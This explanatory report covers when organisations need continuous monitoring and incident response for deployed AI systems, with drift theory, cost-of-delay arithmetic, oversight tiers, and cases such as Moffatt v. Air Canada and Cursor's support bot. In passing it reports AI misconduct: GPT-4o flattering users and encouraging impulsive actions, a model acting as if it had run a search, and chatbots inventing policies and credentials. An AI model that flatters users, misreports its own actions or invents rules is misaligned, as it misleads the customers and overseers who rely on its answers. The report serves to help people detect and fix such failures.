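# Which organisations need continuous AI monitoring and incident response, and what the work involves

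## Why a test at launch does not stay valid

An AI system is a model together with the instructions, data sources, tools, filters and ordinary software around it. A bank's chat assistant, for example, may combine a language model, written instructions that set its tone and limits, a link to the bank's help pages, and code that looks up a customer's balance. The provider of a system or model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or services. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds its own assistant on a language model it rents from a technology company. The bank is then the provider and deployer of the assistant, while the technology company remains the provider of the model.

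Much of the work on making such systems safe is done as a project with a fixed end date. Testers put prepared questions and attacks to the system, engineers fix what goes wrong, and someone signs off the launch. The organisation then has test results, a list of fixes, documents that describe the system's purpose and limits, and perhaps a dashboard. All of these keep some value, but once the project ends, nobody reads a sample of conversations, reruns the tests after a change, or is responsible for answering when a customer reports something strange. The dashboard may still display figures that nobody has a duty to look at. The alternative is continuous oversight, in which named people are responsible for monitoring the system, checking changes and responding to incidents for as long as it is in use.

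A launch test measures how one version of a system performs on one set of inputs over a few days. The result remains a good guide only while the version and the inputs stay roughly the same, and in practice they rarely do.

### How a system that passed can fail later

The simplest reason is that the world changes. A tax assistant that passed its tests in December can be wrong in January because the rates have changed. The way people use a system changes too. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests written for the earlier pattern of use would have covered little of the later one.

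The model can also change. Many deployers use a supplier's model through an API, an interface to which their own software sends requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers update the model, its safety policies and the systems that run it while the API address, or endpoint, stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected undisclosed changes across 29 of them. No supplier confirmed a particular change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, but a deployer's tests at launch would cover neither.

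Changes to the software around a model can also make a launch test out of date. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in some resumed sessions, and a new instruction to keep replies short. The underlying model service was unaffected. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks without seeing a loss of quality, but broader tests it ran during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

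Connected data and tools create the same problem for much smaller organisations. An employee who edits a help page may change an assistant's answers without knowing that the assistant reads it. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for language-model systems, calls one-time evaluation inadequate where models, search indexes, tools and policies change repeatedly. Tests before launch also often leave out the live tools, for good reason. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service assistants on simulated conversations, running 100 in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. But Nubank replaces any tool that could alter a record with a stand-in, so the real systems behind those tools remain untested until launch.

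Attackers also adapt. A launch test contains the attacks its writers knew of, but the public can keep inventing new ones and sharing those that work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a jailbreak (a message written to make a model break its rules) can look ineffective and still succeed if someone repeats it often enough. Threats can also come from inside the organisation. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

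Finally, some failures are too rare for a test to find. If each conversation has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it, while an assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month will produce about five cases every month. The gap between test size and actual use is far greater for the largest systems. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed language models at billions.

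A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that the estimate may change substantially. Even a tenth of that number, about 56,000 people a week, would be more than any test panel could represent.

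Better tests help, but their forecasts can still be far off. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

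Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, which engineers can reduce. Rare failures and shifting patterns of use are harder to deal with. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In their data, the frequency of a typical misbehaviour also varied more during a single model's life than between that model and its successor. That comparison doesn't separate changes in users from adjustments OpenAI made along the way, but both would have affected anyone relying on the launch test.

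### Changed inputs and changed right answers

The word "drift" covers changes after launch in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, that can make the system less accurate. It helps to keep the two apart, because they show up in different places. Write *X* for the input and *Y* for the right answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, gives the standard definitions:

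- Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*), the mix of inputs, while P(*Y*|*X*), the right answer for a given input, stays the same.
- Label shift is a change in P(*Y*), how common each right answer is, while P(*X*|*Y*), what the cases behind each answer look like, stays the same.
- Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*) while the mix of inputs stays the same.

Suppose a delivery company's assistant answers 80% of questions about late parcels correctly and 98% of all others. In a normal week, late parcels make up a tenth of the questions, and overall accuracy is about 96%. After a storm they make up half, and accuracy falls to 89%, although the assistant is no worse at any single question. This change in the mix of questions is an example of covariate shift. Concept drift occurs if the company cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, because customers ask the same questions but last week's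 correct answer is now wrong. A fraud filter faces label shift when fraud rises from one payment in 1,000 to one in 100 but each fraudulent payment looks much like the earlier ones.

Drift also varies in pace. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and incremental drift, which proceeds by slight changes. Drift can also be recurrent, as with the seasons, so a test in spring may not show how a system will perform during the Christmas rush.

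A deployer can detect changes in the inputs by statistically comparing only recent inputs with earlier ones. Changes in the correct answers are harder to detect, because someone has to know what the correct answers now are. In medicine, these may arrive months later or not at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the substitutes in use, such as billing codes, or hospital readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. Monitoring accuracy is not enough. The training chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a marked shift in the data caused by COVID-19, but a detector applied to the data itself did.

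### Why the failures are quiet

Ordinary software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error message. An AI system that goes wrong usually keeps running and returns something plausible. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant with instructions to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, it occasionally ignores the instruction. The software reports no error, and tools that record only errors and response times have nothing to pick up. Customer satisfaction slips, and by the time anyone sees the pattern it is weeks old. (*AI Assurance* files this under "model drift", although here the model has changed and not the inputs or the right answers.)

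Something close to this invented example happened at Anthropic in 2025. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault that began on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs had appeared by then. The company's evaluations missed the decline, in part because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic did not start an investigation until late August. The time to detection, meaning the time from the start of a fault until someone responsible knows of it, was therefore several weeks, even at a company with far more specialists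 than most deployers have.

With one of those bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Some of this variability is normal, and Chauvin and colleagues give two reasons for it. Language models usually pick each next word at random according to a set of probabilities, and those probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests it is processing. A single pass in a test is therefore weak evidence. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in twenty, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of recording a success. The variability also makes failures harder to investigate, because an engineer who repeats a customer's question may well get a good answer and close the complaint.

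### Monitoring, retraining oversight and incident response

Continuous oversight has three parts. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use. Retraining oversight means checking changes to the system before and after they go live. Strictly, retraining means refitting a model, wholly or partly, on new data, but a supplier's update or a rewritten instruction needs the same care. Incident response begins when a system's behaviour or failure causes harm or nearly does. It includes containment, which stops further harm before anyone knows the cause, and often rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version.

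Testing, monitoring and incident response inform one another. If monitoring shows that accuracy is falling, the team may retrain the model. The retrained model then needs testing, and monitoring once it is live. If it does harm, the response team finds out why, and the finding leads to a new test or alarm.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of a problem its launch tests had missed. The update did well on those tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say, and it went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. Because staff were still monitoring its use over the weekend, they saw by Sunday that the model was validating users' doubts and encouraging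 impulsive actions. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding tests for sycophancy to its checks on future updates.

### The state of the practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025, which included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and arrived at six kinds of monitoring. The questions below come from the report, and the examples,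 all for a customer-service assistant, are illustrations.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it still state the returns policy correctly? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does it reply at the usual speed on a busy day? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do customers understand its replies, and that software wrote them? |
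| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a caller extract another customer's address? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the company delete transcripts on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers end up with worse service? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds overlap, but the list is useful for checking whether a monitoring plan is too narrow. A team that watches only uptime and response speed covers only the operational row, and would have missed both the travel assistant's fault and GPT-4o's flattery.

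The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring after launch are still "nascent", although participants agreed that such monitoring is necessary. Practitioners said that it is often unclear what to measure, that they lack reliable sets of right answers to measure against, and that outside evaluations "are often one-off events". This is evidence about what experts think and publish, gathered from notes and not recordings, and the study did not test how well any method works. It suggests that an organisation cannot simply adopt an accepted standard for monitoring and will have to make many of the choices itself. Participants had not settled several of the most basic ones, including who should do the monitoring, how often, and whether the effort should depend on the level of risk.

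## How to decide whether an organisation needs continuous oversight

Regulators and public bodies mostly assume that monitoring effort should depend on risk, but an organisation still has to work out what that means for its own systems.

The decision concerns one AI system at a time. The same hospital may use a dictation tool that someone should look at twice a year and an alarm for deteriorating patients that needs cover all night. An organisation needs continuous oversight if at least one of its systems does. Seven questions, taken in this order, settle most cases:

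1. How bad is the worst plausible error, and can anyone undo it?
2. How many decisions does the system make before anyone looks?
3. Does a person check each output before it takes effect?
4. How often do the model, the data or the users change?
5. Would a wrong output show itself?
6. Does a law demand monitoring?
7. Who can stop the system at night?

Severity comes first because severe enough harm can justify continuous oversight on its own. Volume, human checks, change and visibility together determine how much damage a fault does before someone finds it, and an organisation can roughly estimate what that damage would cost. A legal duty to monitor sets a minimum regardless of that cost. The question about nights comes last because an alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it.

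### Answering the questions

The worst plausible error depends on what the system can do, which may be more than its designers intended. An assistant that only answers questions can misinform a customer, while one with access to the payment system can also send money to the wrong person. Reversibility matters as much as size, since a shop can refund a wrong charge but nobody can undo a course of unnecessary chemotherapy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems in the Canadian government, assigns one of four impact levels based partly on a decision's duration and reversibility. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a proposed framework, adds the chance that someone will detect an error before it does harm.

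Not everyone agrees that complexity belongs on the list. Singapore's proposed guidelines would have financial firms grade each use of AI by impact, complexity and reliance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. ASIFMA (2026), an industry body for Asian financial markets, replied that complexity is an unreliable guide because risk comes from how a firm uses a system and how much the firm depends on it. ASIFMA is surely right about severity, since a simple formula that stops someone's benefits can do more harm than a large language model that drafts party invitations. Complexity matters more for visibility, because faults in a complicated system are often harder to notice and trace.

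An organisation can measure volume by counting the decisions a system makes between reviews. A system that makes 20,000 decisions a day and is reviewed every 30 days makes 600,000 between reviews. Having a person check each output before it takes effect can reduce the number of unchecked decisions to zero. This requires the reviewer to read the source material, such as the full document behind a summary, and to have enough time to do so and the freedom to disagree with the output.

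Many organisations let AI act without a person's prior approval. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI actions before they happen, while 26% said that people review a selection afterwards, 11% said that people step in only after an alert, and 20% did not know.

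An organisation can usually answer the question about change by listing what changed in the past year, such as supplier updates, edited instructions, new products and new groups of users. The list may be empty for a tool that runs a fixed version of a model on the same kind of document for the same ten people.

Some errors are easy to notice, as when a parcel with the wrong address comes back and the sender complains. Others go unnoticed, especially when the error is that something fails to happen. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (2025) describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the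 decline, said that it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Doctors could hardly notice reminders that never appeared, and only a routine technical check revealed the problem.

An organisation also cannot assume that automated monitors will detect its incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

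The answer to the question about nights should be a name and a phone number. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. The same poll found that only 12% had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI that their organisation regularly tested. The poll collected opinions rather than results from timed drills, so actual readiness could be better or worse. An organisation with nobody available at night doesn't necessarily have to hire someone. It can turn the assistant off outside office hours, or stop it from issuing refunds until the morning.

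### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the price of finding a fault late:

Cost of delay = daily volume × added error rate × cost per error × days until stopped

The added error rate is the increase over the system's normal rate. The days until stopped include the time to detect the fault and the time to contain it.

Suppose a retailer's support assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day. It normally gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of them, or 100 a day. After an unnoticed change, it does so in 1.5%, or 300 a day. If each wrong answer costs $30 in repeat calls, refunds and lost business, the 200 extra errors cost $6,000 a day. Suppose also that an internal tool that summarises 200 documents a day has the same rise in its error rate, at the same cost per error. In either case, continuous oversight would cost $400,000 a year and cut the time taken to stop the fault from 45 days to 5.

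| | Retailer's support assistant | Internal summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 20,000 | 200 |
| Extra errors per day | 200 | 2 |
| Extra cost per day | $6,000 | $60 |
| Cost if stopped after 45 days | $270,000 | $2,700 |
| Cost if stopped after 5 days | $30,000 | $300 |
| Saving per fault | $240,000 | $2,400 |
| Faults per year at which oversight pays for itself | about 1.7 | about 167 |

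Catching two such faults a year would more than cover the retailer's cost of oversight. The summariser's fault would cost its owner $21,900 if it went uncorrected for a whole year, a small fraction of the cost of oversight.

The least certain input is usually the cost per error. If the retailer's true figure is $15, oversight needs about 3.3 faults a year to pay for itself, and if it is $60, one fault is more than enough. The assumption of 45 days is more plausible than it may look. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each of the three changes behind those complaints affected a different group of users on its own schedule. Users therefore described very different symptoms, which made a single cause harder to find. Repairs can also be slow. In the study of cloud incidents, those in generative AI services took about 70% longer to mitigate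 on average than the others (1.12 time units against 0.65).

### When the worst case should decide

The formula works for harms that are frequent, small and reversible, but it can mislead badly when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose a second system makes no small errors but has a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of causing a $30 million loss. Its average cost is also $6,000 a day, the same as the retailer's fault. The chance of the loss occurring in any one year is only about 7%, so in most years the company will record no loss from the system. When the loss does come, it may be large enough to close the company, whereas the retailer's fault is a manageable expense.

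When failures are rare, nobody knows the probability to put into the formula either. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At 200 outputs a day, the number of serious errors in a year could be anywhere from none to about 220, so an average based on that range is close to a guess.

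Irreversible harm also invalidates the formula's last term. Stopping the retailer's fault on day 5 instead of day 45 avoids most of the loss. But if a system's first error kills someone, a fast response can prevent a second death but cannot undo the first. A system that could do this needs a barrier before its output takes effect, such as approval by a competent person or a hard limit on what the system may do. It also needs continuous oversight to make sure the barrier still works.

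Scoring schemes that add up points can also hide a severe answer. In the Canadian questionnaire, the questions about impact account for at most 52 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). No real system would score zero on everything else, but low scores for the project and its data can still offset a high score for impact. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. An organisation deciding whether it needs continuous oversight would be safer assuming the worst until it knows the answer.

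An organisation should therefore consider the worst plausible error before doing any arithmetic. If that error could kill or seriously injure someone, take away their home or liberty, or cause a loss the organisation could not survive, and could take effect before a competent person steps in, the system needs continuous oversight. The error must be plausible because almost any software could cause a catastrophe in some imaginable scenario. A reasonable test is whether someone can describe the steps from the wrong output to the harm without assuming that several people ignore something obvious.

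### The case for time-boxed work

For systems that fall below that line, there is a good case for a project with an end date, because oversight is expensive. Auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford Health Care took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, chief data scientist Nigam Shah told KFF Health News. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need almost 2,900 hours to audit each of them once, more than a full-time employee works in a year. Shah asked whether AI in health care would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. A hospital that monitors its scheduling software as closely as its sepsis alarm will also probably monitor the alarm less well.

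The retailer's case for continuous oversight is also weaker when the alternative is a cheaper periodic review rather than no review at all. Suppose a monthly review costs $60,000 a year. A fault that starts on a random day waits 15 days on average for the next review, and so costs $90,000. Compared with doing nothing for 45 days, the review saves $180,000 per fault and pays for itself with one fault every three years. Continuous oversight would save a further $60,000 per fault but cost another $340,000 a year. On these losses alone, the retailer would need nearly six such faults a year to justify the extra spending. This assumes that the review reliably finds the fault. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations can expect 1.5 wrong answers during a fault instead of the usual 0.5. That difference is easy to miss, so the sample would have to be much larger.

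False alarms add to the work of monitoring. If software tests the assistant every hour and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, staff will receive about 88 false alarms a year. If there are two real faults in the same year, about 98% of the alarms are false, and staff who learn this tend to respond slowly. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk over time, describes an earlier method called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a small set of true answers with machine-generated ones and guarantees a limit on false alarms. But a method that rarely raises a false alarm can still miss real faults, and someone has to supply the true answers. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because it often means that staff or software read what customers wrote.

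Another objection, that the deployer would be paying twice because the supplier already monitors the model, is partly right. A deployer gains little by repeating the checks the supplier runs on its own servers. ASIFMA also asks regulators to let firms use their existing risk management structures. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, similarly advises hospitals to use existing quality, safety and compliance teams where possible.

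The same guidance still calls local monitoring critical, because developers often build these tools elsewhere and nobody may have consistently reviewed them in the hospital's own setting. A supplier also doesn't know when a deployer changes its own rules, such as a shop's returns policy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Anthropic does monitor its products, but it traced the decline in Claude Code after users had reported it. The objection therefore holds for faults that the supplier can see and has agreed to report, and the deployer should get that agreement in the contract.

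Finally, some of the advice in favour of continuous monitoring comes from firms that sell it. The consultancy Elevate Consult accepts that stable settings may tolerate weekly or monthly checks, but still calls continuous monitoring the best practice for them. Rao and colleagues describe a rapidly growing market in monitoring tools, and one of their workshop participants asked whether anyone had assessed the products. Sellers can still be right, and ASIFMA has an interest too, since it represents firms that would have to pay for the extra work. Recommendations from bodies with nothing to sell are better evidence, and they also favour less monitoring for less important systems. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US banking regulators in April 2026, links the frequency of monitoring to a model's importance. It is non-binding and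 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The case for time-boxed work is strong where errors are minor, reversible and easy to notice, or where a person actually checks each output. It is weak where faults can go unnoticed across a large number of outputs, and it fails where a single error can do irreparable harm.

### Three levels of oversight

An organisation can use the cost-of-delay formula to work out how long a fault may last, by dividing the most it is prepared to lose to one fault by the daily cost. With a limit of $30,000, the retailer has 5 days to find and stop the fault, and the owner of the summariser has 500. A town council whose assistant answers 2,000 questions a day, with the same rise in errors and cost per error, would lose $600 a day and have 50 days. These three time limits correspond to three levels of oversight.

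The lowest level is a project with an end test. It suits a system that could go wrong for a year or more without exceeding the limit. The team tests the system and fixes what it finds. Before closing the project, it records the version it tested, a named owner and the events that would reopen the decision. The Federal Reserve's guidance is similar for models that a bank considers immaterial, where the bank may do little more than identify them and monitor their performance and the conditions that could make them material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is stricter and calls for monitoring every system from deployment to retirement, although the form may vary with the risk. For a summariser whose readers have the original documents open, it would arguably be enough for readers to send corrections to a named person.

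The middle level is scheduled review, for systems that allow weeks or months to catch and repair a fault. On fixed dates and after every significant change, a named person reruns the launch tests and reads a sample of recent outputs. The interval between reviews should leave time for repairs within the number of days the formula allows, so the council with 50 days could choose a monthly review. Practice varies widely. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, notes that its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year. In Australia, government agencies must review their high-risk uses of AI annually under a board or senior executive, according to ACS (2025), the country's professional association for IT. A yearly review is not enough by itself for a high-risk system, because a fault that starts the day after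 one review could last until the next. The Australian Government's *Statement 38*, part of its technical standard for AI, also requires agencies to monitor drift and safety and to make sure that operators know when, why and how to intervene.

The highest level is continuous oversight with an on-call rota, a schedule of who must answer an alarm at each hour. It is for systems where a fault can be allowed to last no more than hours or a few days, and for systems whose worst case is serious enough to require this level on its own. The person on call needs the authority to switch the system off without waiting for a manager. If the system runs only in office hours, the rota need cover only those hours.

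The following placements are illustrations, and different answers to the seven questions would change them.

| Organisation and system | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Museum that labels its photo archive once | Staff check the labels, and the work ends | Project with an end test |
| Law firm that summarises 200 internal documents a day | Readers have the originals, and a fault costs little | Project with an end test |
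| Town council with an assistant for questions about bins and opening hours | Errors are mild, but the facts change | Monthly review |
| Small bank that forecasts how much cash its branches need | Staff see errors within days, and the model rarely changes | Yearly review, and after changes |
| Government department that ranks grant applications for officials | Officials decide each case, but a bias in the ranking would be hard to see | Quarterly review |
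| Large retailer with 20,000 support conversations a day | Volume is high, and products and policies change weekly | Continuous oversight |
| Payments company that blocks suspected fraud automatically | Criminals adapt, and a wrong block takes effect at once | Continuous oversight |
| Hospital that relies on AI to warn of deteriorating patients | A missed warning is silent and can be fatal | Continuous oversight |

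The retailer is the hardest case to decide. If it rarely changed its assistant and could absorb a loss of $180,000, a monthly review would be enough. With new promotions and edited help pages every week, six faults a year is realistic, and the case for continuous oversight is much stronger.

### Events that change the level

A system can outgrow its level without anyone deciding that it should. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* asks departments for a new impact assessment when a system undergoes significant modifications, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where volumes are high or the environment changes quickly. An owner should go back to the seven questions when any of the following happens:

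- The system gains a tool that lets it act, such as issuing refunds or changing records.
- The organisation opens an internal system to customers, or extends it to a new country or language.
- Staff stop checking each output, officially or because they have come to trust it.
- Volume grows several times over.
- The supplier replaces the model or starts to update it more often.
- The system causes harm or nearly does.
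- A new legal duty takes effect.

An organisation can also reasonably reduce its oversight after it restores human approval, removes a risky function or freezes the model's version. A quiet year is a weaker reason. If someone was looking for faults, it suggests that ordinary ones are less frequent than the organisation had assumed, but it is almost no evidence about a disaster with a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each day.

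A small change in how people use a system can make its errors much more expensive. For example, the law firm might start sending its summaries straight to clients, with no lawyer reading them first. The model would be the same and would still handle 200 documents a day. But if a wrong summary then cost $3,000 in corrections and complaints instead of $30, the two extra errors would cost $6,000 a day, as much as the retailer's 200.

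## Customer service and other customer-facing automation

Customer-facing automation includes chat assistants on websites, voice agents that answer the phone, and software that handles refunds, insurance claims and bookings. The output reaches the customer before any employee has seen it. Most of these systems also score badly on several of the other questions. They handle many conversations, and the prices and policies they describe keep changing. Anyone can use them, including people who want to exploit them. If an assistant runs day and night, a team that works 40 hours a week is away for more than three-quarters of that time.

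Customer-facing assistants also need sustained oversight because misinformed customers usually don't know they were misinformed. Someone wrongly told that their policy doesn't cover a damaged suitcase will probably drop the claim. Suppose an insurer's assistant has 5,000 conversations a day and gives a wrong answer in 1% of them, and one in 50 affected customers complains. The insurer then hears about one of the 50 errors each day. If the error rate doubles, it hears about two a day, and it could be weeks before anyone sees a pattern.

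### Who answers for a chatbot's words

The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

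Moffatt bought the ticket, applied for the reduction on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, 89 days after the chatbot gave that answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund. The fault may have been more than 89 days old, since Moffatt was not necessarily the first to ask.

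The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part to believe. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

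Other companies can't learn from the decision how much testing or monitoring would count as reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, criticises the tribunal for not explaining what the negligence consisted of.

A higher court has since been stricter. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. According to the judgment, which the association published, the chatbot on Aesthetify's website gave three false answers about the company's two managing directors on 3 April 2025. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification.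 The other two answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The association sent a formal warning on 10 April. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the warning arrived, then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. It refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims, so the association sued.

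Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it using only the company's own accurate texts, and that the public knows such answers are unreliable. The court rejected these arguments. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control, and took the ease of repairing it as proof of that control. It found that many consumers place particular trust in a machine's answers. It also held that the company should have foreseen such an obvious question and made sure before launch that the chatbot would answer it correctly. The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

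The ruling was open to appeal as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary. Other German courts have reached similar results outside customer service. For example, a court in Hamburg held the operator of Grok liable for a false claim about an association's funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In the United States, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision as of June, although a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

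Monitoring helps a company in different ways under the Canadian and German approaches. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, records of careful monitoring could help the company's defence. Under the Hamm court's main reasoning, the chatbot's statement is the company's own act, so care is no excuse. Monitoring then helps by reducing how long the false statement stays up. An injunction also creates continuing work, because Aesthetify has to make sure that every later version of its chatbot avoids the forbidden claims, whatever its contractor or model supplier changes.

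### Invented policies

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a real policy, but a language model can also invent a policy. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and quickly received a reply from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. Sam was an AI system, and there was no such rule. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that the user did not suspect this, and that other users took the reply as official confirmation of a new policy.

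The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations within the same week. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the policy did not exist. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* notes that Truell traced the logouts to a bug in how the software managed sessions.

A launch test was unlikely to catch this, because nobody writes test questions about an undiscovered bug. The invented rule also made the bug harder to detect, because companies learn about faults in their products partly from support requests, and the assistant explained this one away as intended behaviour. Cursor's customers are programmers who compare notes in public, so the error came to light within days. Customers of a pension fund who each received the same invented rule by private message might not discover the error for years.

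### Promises, refunds and bookings

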